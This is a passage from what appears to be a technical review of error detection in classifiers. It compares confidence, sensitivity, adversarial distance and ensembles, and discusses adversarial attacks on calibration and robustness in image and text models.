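| Pretrained vision transformers with a new output layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen pretrained designs, tested on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five output layers on one network | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

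Confidence was better on average than the consistency score for every kind of network. For the first group, the difference was 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073. The consistency score required seven forward passes per image and in practice took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as confidence.

Part of the deficit might come from how the score is built. Many predictions stay the same under all six changes, and $S$ cannot rank these predictions. $D$ does not register a switch from one class at 0.8 to another at 0.8. But Kalita and Singh tried three other versions of $D$, and the best raised the area only from 0.819 to 0.833. Stronger image changes made the score worse.

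They then checked whether sensitivity adds anything once confidence or the margin is known:

- Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, $S$ separated errors from correct predictions no better than chance (0.508). The margin reached 0.773.
- Adding $S$ to a detector that used confidence and the margin changed its area by 0.001.
- Among images with similar margins, the size of the logit movement had an area of 0.515, and $S$ had 0.535.

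The last result tests the theory most directly. The networks' logits moved by about the same amount for correct and incorrect predictions, so the predictions that changed were mostly those with small margins. Kalita and Singh also report a partial correlation between $S$ and the margin, rather than between $S$ and error. Controlling for confidence reduced the correlation from an average of 0.55 to 0.07.

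Averaging the probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image beat ordinary confidence on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.939 compared with 0.920, but it did no better on the thirteen pretrained designs. This score uses the altered copies to estimate the probabilities better, not to measure how much they change.

### Noise and attacks

The argument for redundancy fails when something distorts the logits. Kalita and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. On the four kinds that add noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Checking only whether a slight blur changed the output worked even better, with an area of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if it changes a prediction,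 the noise had probably caused that prediction. Two noisy images can therefore have the same logits but respond differently to blurring, depending on whether the prediction is right.

Using this in practice is harder. A detector has to learn how much weight to give consistency, and how much it gained from consistency under noise depended on the labelled images used to fit it:

| Images used to fit the detector | Gain in area under noise |
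|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Corruptions other than noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

A developer who has not anticipated noise would gain almost nothing from adding consistency. On blurred images, a detector fitted on the other families of corruption did 0.046 worse with consistency than without it.

Adversarial attacks also distort confidence. In one test, an attack changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a 0-to-255 scale. Confidence separated clean from attacked images with an area of only 0.37. This is worse than chance because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. The consistency score reached 0.83, and the movement of the last hidden layer under the same six changes reached 0.91.

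An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for changes that keep the prediction stable. When Kalita and Singh gave this goal a high weight and allowed pixel changes of up to 4, the consistency score's area fell to 0.09, but only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored the detector.

### A large margin beside a steep slope

A small change to the input can alter even a prediction with a large margin if the logits are steep enough. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at some input while being arbitrarily sensitive around it.

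The proof constructs such a classifier. Pick an input $x_0$ that belongs to class 1 and any direction, and let $t$ be the distance moved from $x_0$ in that direction. Define the two logits as

$$z_1 = A - nt, \qquad z_2 = 0$$

At $x_0$, $t$ is zero, so the margin is $A$ and the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-A})$. Increasing $A$ can make the margin arbitrarily large and the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Moving a distance $t$, however small, changes the first logit by $nt$, so the local Lipschitz constant is at least $n$. We can make $n$ arbitrarily large without changing the margin or loss at $x_0$.

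With $A = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.99995 at $x_0$, but the predicted class changes only 0.01 units away.

The theorem rules out any general guarantee that a confident prediction is locally stable, but it does not show that measuring sensitivity helps find errors. The constructed classifier is linear, so its logits are equally steep everywhere and its margin at any input is exactly $n$ times the distance to the boundary. Confidence in this classifier therefore already ranks inputs by how easily their predictions change, and sensitivity adds nothing. Sensitivity could add something only in a classifier that is steeper at some inputs than at others with the same margin. Even then, predictions at the steeper inputs would be easier to change but not necessarily wrong more often.

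The theorem also does not show how often trained networks behave like this. Kalita and Singh found almost no correlation between margin and the size of logit movements in their convolutional networks (a rank correlation of −0.02), which suggests that a large margin does not imply small movements in practice. Yet the size of the logit movement hardly helped identify errors among images with similar margins.

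Asante and colleagues instead use sensitivity to choose which training images to include in adversarial training. They measure an image's sensitivity by altering it at random and dividing the change in the logits by the size of the alteration. On CIFAR-10, they attacked only the most sensitive 20% of each training batch, and the resulting network classified 38.5% of attacked test images correctly. Choosing by margin gave 31.9%, no better than choosing at random. Sensitivity therefore contained information that the margin lacked, but that information was about which images help a network learn to resist attacks, not which predictions are wrong.

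### Adversarial distance as an error detector

Adversarial distance combines the margin with the steepness of the logits. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses it to detect errors, measuring the distance by the largest change to any pixel. Its faster method finds a direction that raises the loss and estimates how quickly the gap between the leading logit and each of the others closes along it. The distance is approximately the gap divided by this rate, for whichever gap closes first. If two inputs both have a gap of 4, but it closes at a rate of 2 for one and 8 for the other, the estimated distances are 2 and 0.5.

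A slower method enlarges the change until the prediction switches, then narrows down the exact distance, using up to 25 forward passes. Yan and Weng also trained networks to make the distance more informative, by pushing correctly classified training images away from the boundary and pulling misclassified ones towards it. On these networks, the areas under the ROC curve for the slower method were:

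| Test images | Network | Confidence | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

Distance was better than confidence on CIFAR-10, about equal on CIFAR-100 and worse on ImageNet, even though the training was designed to help distance. Distance was also better on CIFAR-10 without the special training, with an area of 0.926 against 0.898 for confidence on an ordinary WideResNet. The confidence scores included a small gradient-based adjustment to each image, so the comparison with plain confidence may differ slightly.

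These figures compare distance with confidence but don't test what distance adds to it. Yan and Weng came closer to that test by keeping only predictions above a confidence threshold. As they raised the threshold, every method got worse at finding errors, but the performance of adversarial distance fell least. This suggests that distance detects some confident errors that the softmax misses, although the remaining predictions could still differ in confidence.

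Making a whole network less sensitive does not necessarily make its errors easier to find. In one experiment by Yan and Weng, adversarial training raised the median distance almost fourfold for correct predictions and threefold for errors, but the area barely changed, from 0.829 to 0.825. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, however, adversarial training raised the area from 0.926 to 0.955.

Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) directly limited the sensitivity of a vision transformer's final layers in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*. The limit barely changed the network's accuracy and confidence on corrupted images. They used the network's uncertainty to find wrong labels in the training data, so their detection results do not show whether sensitivity helps find wrong predictions.

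### Unusually short distances at a given confidence

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, ran the most direct test of whether short adversarial distances indicate errors beyond what confidence predicts. They used an attack that needs only the predicted class. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier puts in another class, then moves it back towards the original for as long as the class stays different. The change that remains is the adversarial distance. They measured it for every image, fitted a smooth curve of this distance against confidence, and selected the images furthest below the curve, which needed much less change than was typical at their confidence.

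The selection's score was the number of errors found divided by the number that the confidences implied. For example, 20 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 should include two errors, so finding eight gives a score of 4. Selecting predictions at random from a well-calibrated classifier gives a score of about 1.

The researchers deliberately gave each of the three classifiers a weakness. They trained one to distinguish cats from dogs without showing it any black cats, trained another on colour faces and tested it on greyscale ones, and overfitted the third to photographs of footwear. They adjusted the confidences by temperature scaling and considered only predictions with confidence above 0.65. On all three datasets, selecting images by distance gave a higher ratio than random selection and three other search methods. For cats and dogs, the ratio was about 4 after 20 images and still above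 2 after 50, while the ratios for the other methods stayed close to 1. The selected images had about the same confidences as randomly selected ones, so the extra errors did not come from choosing less confident predictions.

This is good evidence that adversarial distance can add information beyond the classifier's own confidence, but the classifiers had unusual weaknesses. The cat classifier had learned to associate light colours with cats, and many of its errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds. The falling ratio also suggests that the benefit is concentrated in the few images with the most unusual distances. On ordinary data, Qin and colleagues found overconfidence among images with short adversarial distances, but they did not compare images with equal confidence.

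### Comparisons with ensembles and other signals

Sensitivity scores should be compared with ensembles, which also require several forward passes per input. There is little evidence on this comparison. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, the consistency score detected errors less well than the ensemble's confidence in all 36 runs. But those ensembles shared every layer except the last and barely improved on a single network, so they were a weak substitute for ensembles of independently trained networks. Yan and Weng did not test an ensemble.

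*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks with a single network designed to represent several opinions, but it does not include a perturbation score. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's area under the precision-recall curve for misclassification was 99.3 out of 100, and the single network's was 99.2. The difference is so small that the choice between them would depend mostly on how much compute each needs.

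The best score may also depend on the data. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark of medical image classifiers under realistic changes in the data, in which no single confidence score was best in every setting.

A network's hidden layers can also provide information that confidence lacks, without any change to the input. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measure how typical an image's internal features are of the class that the network predicts. They point out that small changes in these features can make an image unusual for its class without changing the softmax confidence. Across five kinds of network and many shifted datasets, their method matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons. The gains were larger where confidence was a poor guide to errors, which agrees with what Kalita and Singh found for consistency under noise. Shin and Kim chose all their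 method's settings using ordinary data, so it needed no examples of the shift, unlike Kalita and Singh's detector.

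## Inputs on which low sensitivity and low uncertainty mislead

Most of the experiments so far used test inputs that resemble the training data. A deployed classifier may also receive inputs from a new source, inputs that belong to none of its classes, and inputs that someone has deliberately altered. The usual correlation weakens on many of these inputs and reverses on some. The classifier can be wrong even when its output barely responds to small input changes and has entropy close to zero.

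### Far from the training data

Take an invented ReLU network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$. Its logits are $z_A = 2h_1$ and $z_B = 2h_2$, so the gap between them is $2x$ everywhere. Suppose that all the training inputs lay between −2 and 2. To the right of them, the network's output looks like this:

| Input $x$ | Probability of A | Slope of the probability | Entropy | Slope of the leading logit |
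|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.035 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000004 | 0.00000004 | 2 |

The network has seen no examples near 10, yet its prediction there is the most confident in the table. If inputs of 5 and above belong to class B, the network gets all of them wrong, even though the slope of the probability and the entropy are both lowest there. The slope of the logit doesn't distinguish these errors either, because it is the same at every input.

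Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks of any size become highly confident far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear within each. A straight ray that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so any ray from the origin eventually stays in one region. There, each logit changes at a constant rate along the ray. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the probability of its class approaches 1.

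The proof requires that no two logits have the same gradient with respect to the input within a region, which should hold for almost any trained network. It covers almost all directions; the exceptions are those in which two logits tie for the highest rate of increase. In the last region the ray enters, the Jacobian of the logits is constant while the softmax gets flatter, so the Jacobian of the probabilities shrinks to zero along the ray.

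Temperature scaling only moves the problem to inputs further out. Dividing the example's logits by 5 gives the input at 10 a probability of 0.982, but the input at 50 still gets 0.999999998.

Hein and colleagues scale every component of the input together, whereas Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, let a single component grow. This could happen if a clinic entered a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the classifier's uncertainty approaches a fixed level as that component grows, provided that every logit depends on every component in each region. They also plotted how strongly the entropy responds to small input changes on a synthetic dataset with two inputs. The response faded with distance from the training data, except along the decision boundaries, which continue outwards.

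Images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them directly, so Hein and colleagues measured confidence on unfamiliar images. They also tried two ways of training a network to be less confident on such images. One adds noise images to the training set and rewards the network for giving all classes equal probability on them. The other first alters each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence was:

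| Images | Ordinary training | With noise images | With altered noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

A network trained on CIFAR-10 can only predict animals and vehicles, so it misclassifies every image of a house number. Without training on noise, the network was still 80% confident on average in these predictions. Training on noise lowered this to about 30% without increasing the error on CIFAR-10 images, but it did not change the network's confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images.

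This training also cannot remove the problem far from the data, because the trained network is still a ReLU network. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 45.3 for the one trained on altered noise. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with either training method.

A network whose output depends on the distance to its training examples can avoid growing confident far away. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps, $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$, one centred on each training input $x_l$. Far from all of them, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues prove that each of $K$ classes has a probability within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training input satisfies

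$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{a}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

where $a$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $a = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance above 2.2. Hein and colleagues called it an important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

Such a network gives high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, but its sensitivity there is still misleadingly low. The bumps are flat far from their centres, so the Jacobian norm goes to zero while the entropy approaches its maximum. On these inputs, a user of this network should trust the entropy and ignore the low sensitivity.

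### Ensembles on unfamiliar inputs

Ulmer and Cinà prove that ensembles of ReLU networks do not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, even though their members may extrapolate differently. As one input component grows, the ensemble's predictive entropy, the variance of its members' probabilities and the mutual information all approach fixed values.

The fixed level can be high. If three of five ensemble members become certain of class A and two of class B, the predictive entropy settles at 0.67 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, and all of it comes from disagreement between members. But this may happen in only a small part of the input space. Suppose five two-class classifiers have straight boundaries through the centre of the training data, each tilted 2° from the next. Far from the centre, they disagree only within two wedges of 8° each, which cover 4% of all directions. In the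 other 96%, all five are confident in the same class, so the ensemble's low uncertainty is as misleading as any single member's.

Ulmer and Cinà wanted to explain earlier experimental failures. They cite work from 2019, including a study by Ovadia and colleagues, as evidence that neural classifiers often fail to identify unfamiliar inputs, and a 2020 study of medical records in which methods designed to measure uncertainty performed poorly on a fairly simple task.

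Under milder shifts, an ensemble's uncertainty may rise, but not enough. For example, the transformer ensemble of Linander and colleagues became only slightly more uncertain on noisy images, although it misclassified most of them.

Disagreement also cannot reveal mistakes that the ensemble members share. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, distinguish two ways in which a pair of networks can both be wrong. They call it wrong disagreement when the networks predict different incorrect classes, such as horse and cat for an image of a dog, and wrong agreement when both predict cat.

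Suppose two networks for ten classes each misclassify 10% of inputs. They agree on a wrong class for about 0.1% of inputs if their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, but for 10% if their errors are identical. If their predicted probabilities are also identical on that 10%, their disagreement there is zero.

Hepburn and colleagues examined whether wrong agreement depends on how similar the networks' weights are. They started two copies of a network from the same weights and trained them on different parts of a dataset, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and satellite images. In one satellite experiment, for example, the two copies learned from images of the same scenes at different light frequencies. The researchers then mixed the two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in varying proportions and computed the loss barrier:

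$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\bigl((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\bigr]$$

A barrier near zero means that the mixtures work about as well as the originals, so the two copies lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. Networks from the same basin tended to share mistakes more often than networks from different basins.

This is a reason to be careful with ensembles that save computation by starting from shared weights. Large training batches and low learning rates also tend to keep networks in the same basin. However, the wrong-agreement rate also rises when networks are less accurate, so a fair comparison of two ensembles needs members of similar accuracy.

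### Changes that should alter the prediction

A classifier can also be insensitive to a change that it ought to respond to, a failure that researchers call excessive invariance. Suppose the correct class of an input is A when $x_1 + x_2$ is positive and B when it is negative. The classifier has learned to use only $x_1$, perhaps because $x_2$ hardly varied in the training data, and its logit gap is $2x_1$. It gives the same output for two inputs that belong to different classes:

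| | Input (2, 0) | Input (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | A | B |
| Predicted class | A | A |
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Slope of the probability | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Adversarial distance | 2 | 2 |

No measure of sensitivity or uncertainty computed from this classifier can separate the two inputs, because the classifier's output does not depend on $x_2$. An ensemble would fail in the same way if all its members had learned to ignore $x_2$.

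Adversarial distance measures how far an input is from the classifier's boundary, which may differ from the true boundary. In the example, the input (2, 0) is 2 units from the classifier's boundary but only 1.41 units from the true one. A developer who trained the classifier to make the same prediction for every input within 1.5 units of this one would be training it to make mistakes, since some of those inputs belong to class B.

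Training a classifier to keep its prediction when an input changes is therefore safe only if the change preserves the correct class. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between images suggest that the usual limits on attacks are small enough for this, but the measurements cover only images in the datasets. A person might be able to turn one digit into another with a change smaller than the distance to the nearest existing example of the other digit.

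The problem is more common in text because changing one word can reverse the correct answer. It also occurs in language models with the label bias that Chen and colleagues corrected, since their predictions may stay the same when the correct class changes.

### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can make a classifier's confidence misleading without changing any of its predictions. Someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested this on a residual network with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer with 93.5%:

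| Effect sought by the attack | Residual network, average confidence | Residual network, calibration error | Transformer, average confidence | Transformer, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Lower confidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Higher confidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Lower on correct predictions, higher on errors | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |

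Raising the transformer's confidence reduced its calibration error, because the transformer had been underconfident. The last row is the most harmful case, and Obadinma and colleagues calculate how bad it could get. If a classifier with $K$ classes and accuracy $q$ had a confidence of 1 on every error and $1/K$ on every correct prediction, its calibration error would be

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{K}\Bigr) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

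For the residual network, this is 0.991. The attacks reached 0.606 because they stopped after a limited number of attempts.

Sensitivity would probably mislead in the same way. An attack that lowers the confidence of a correct prediction moves the image towards the decision boundary, where the probabilities are most sensitive, while an attack that raises the confidence of an error moves the image away from it. A user who sent the most sensitive images to an expert would then send many correctly classified images and few of the misclassified ones.

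Attack detectors also worked less well than usual. On CIFAR-100, one detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for ordinary attacks on the residual network but only 0.55, barely better than chance, for the attack in the last row.

Averaging two networks gave limited protection. Obadinma and colleagues altered images to lower the transformer's confidence, then classified them with an ensemble of the transformer and the residual network. The stronger of two versions of the attack reduced the ensemble's average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, while its calibration error rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. The calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen from at least 89% to below 69%. The altered images were chosen to leave the transformer's predictions unchanged, but many of the ensemble's predictions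 changed. The ensemble's confidence fell along with its accuracy, so in this case its uncertainty still reflected its higher error rate.

Adversarial training helps to keep the calibration stable, sometimes at a high price. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, also attacked confidence without changing predictions. They allowed pixel changes of up to 2 on a 0-to-255 scale for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

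| Dataset and training | No attack | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.70 | 47.23 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.03 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.06 | 18.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.69 | 25.59 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training prevented most of the damage. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had worse calibration before any attack than the ordinary network had under attack. The 47.23 figure is for an attacker who knows the correct class of each image. For an attacker without that knowledge, the worst result on ImageNet was 25.17.

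### Certified limits on calibration error

Testing against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one, so Emde and colleagues compute limits on how much any attack of a given size could worsen calibration. They start from a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and combines the predictions. Earlier work showed how to calculate, for each input, a distance within which the predicted class provably stays the same and a range within which the confidence must stay.

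These ranges give an exact worst case for the Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, with correct predictions counted as 1 and errors as 0. The worst case is the lowest possible confidence $l_n$ on every correct prediction and the highest possible confidence $u_n$ on every error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Bigr]$$

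For example, suppose a classifier makes a correct prediction with confidence 0.8, which an attack could shift anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and a wrong one with confidence 0.6, which an attack could shift anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. The Brier score over the two predictions is 0.20 without an attack and at most 0.365 with one.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into a different bin. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the combination of confidences and bins that gives the largest error. The search may miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate of the worst-case error and not a guaranteed upper bound.

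They also fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on images altered to harm calibration. For networks with close to the best certified accuracy at each distance, the lowest estimated worst-case calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Size of the permitted change | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Fine-tuned for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 |
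| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 47.1 |

The size of a change is its Euclidean length, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 1 could alter each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The CIFAR-10 attacks described above could alter each value by 8 on that scale, which gives a length of up to 1.74, so even the largest certificate in the table does not cover them.

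Fine-tuning helped most against larger changes, but the remaining errors were still too large for the confidences to be of much use. On ImageNet, fine-tuning made a difference of only 1–2%. The method also requires a lot of computation; Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. It considers only predictions whose class is provably stable. Some of those predictions are wrong, and the certificate guarantees that a small change will not correct them.

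### Lower uncertainty on attacked images

Attacks that change the predicted class can also make a classifier more certain. Lu, Tao and colleagues studied this in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2026). CLIP compares an image with short descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog" and predicts the class whose description matches best, so it can classify images from a dataset without training on that dataset's labels.

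When attacks changed each pixel of CIFAR-10 images by at most 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, CLIP's accuracy fell from 88% to between 3% and 10%, depending on the attack. The model's uncertainty was often lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Lu, Tao and colleagues report the same trend on several other datasets.

Ordinary classifiers can behave the same way. When Hein and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with larger pixel changes, its average confidence rose from 95% to nearly 100%. This is probably because the attacks kept raising the loss after the predicted class changed, which pushed the images deep into the wrong class's region. Storm and colleagues saw sensitivity rise and then fall along such a path from a 9 to a 4. An attack that stopped just beyond the boundary would leave both sensitivity and uncertainty high.

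Hein and colleagues designed their training on altered noise for unfamiliar images. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, it reduced average confidence to 63%. However, the area under the ROC curve for separating attacked from ordinary images by confidence rose only from 0.03, which means attacked images nearly always received higher confidence, to 0.51, which is about chance.

To restore CLIP's uncertainty, Lu, Tao and colleagues interpret its scores as amounts of evidence for each class. Evidence of 2 for a dog and 1 for a cat gives the same softmax probabilities as evidence of 200 and 100, even though the first prediction is based on much less evidence. Their training method alters images to cause errors, then teaches the model to produce about the same evidence for each altered image as for the original, both in total and in each class's share.

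Across 16 datasets, this raised CLIP's average accuracy under the strongest attack to 30.6%. The paper gives the original CLIP's accuracy under this attack as 0.5% in one table and 5.6% in another. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. An earlier training method was about as accurate under attack (30.5%) but reached only 49.9% on ordinary images. Under a stronger attack, the new method also had a lower calibration error than the methods it was compared with.

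The results were much worse on images unlike those CLIP had learned from. On satellite photographs, accuracy under attack was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for an older method. Even a model that met the training goal perfectly would be equally uncertain about an attacked image and its original. Its uncertainty would no longer fall under attack, but it wouldn't help to identify the attack either.

### Miscalibration that looks like robustness

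Adversarial distance and accuracy under attack both depend on a search for an input change that alters the prediction. If the search fails, the classifier looks less sensitive than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows that extreme confidence can make this search fail on text classifiers.

Scaling up the logits does not change the predicted class, so a fixed set of altered texts would fool the original and the rescaled classifier equally often. But many attacks choose their next alteration based on how much the previous ones changed the classifier's confidence. If the confidence stays close to 100% after every alteration, the attack has almost no information for choosing the next one.

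Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a language model that they trained to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The accuracy on attacked reviews was:

| Classifier | Attack on words (BAE) | Attack on words (TextFooler) | Attack on letters (DeepWordBug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.1% |
| Logits scaled up | 37.7% | 54.4% | 65.6% |
| Logits scaled up, attack run after recalibration | 31.4% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
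| Trained with normalised gradients | 33.7% | 47.2% | 59.1% |
| Trained with normalised gradients, attack run after recalibration | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.1% |

Scaling up the logits made the classifier look up to three times as robust. The researchers then used temperature scaling to bring the confidences back to sensible values, searched for altered reviews using this recalibrated classifier, and tested those reviews on the overconfident one. Nearly all of the apparent gain disappeared.

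A developer can create this effect by accident. Some training methods meant to improve robustness rescale the gradients to a standard size at each step, and Raina and colleagues found that this alone made the classifier extremely overconfident. The overconfidence is easy to overlook because the original classifier's average confidence was already 97%, compared with 99.98% for the one trained with rescaled gradients. Extreme underconfidence also hid some of the classifier's weaknesses. Recalibrating on ordinary reviews did not fully expose them, so the researchers had to choose the temperature that made the attacks most successful.

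Raina and colleagues recommend that every test of robustness include temperature scaling. They also found that a related change to training, dividing the logits by 200, produced a real improvement in robustness. This division encourages a network to push the logits of different classes further apart. After recalibration, accuracy under the letter attack rose from 21.1% to 35.2%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. They tested only models that encode a text and classify it, such as BERT and DeBERTa, and leave open whether larger generative models are affected in the same way.
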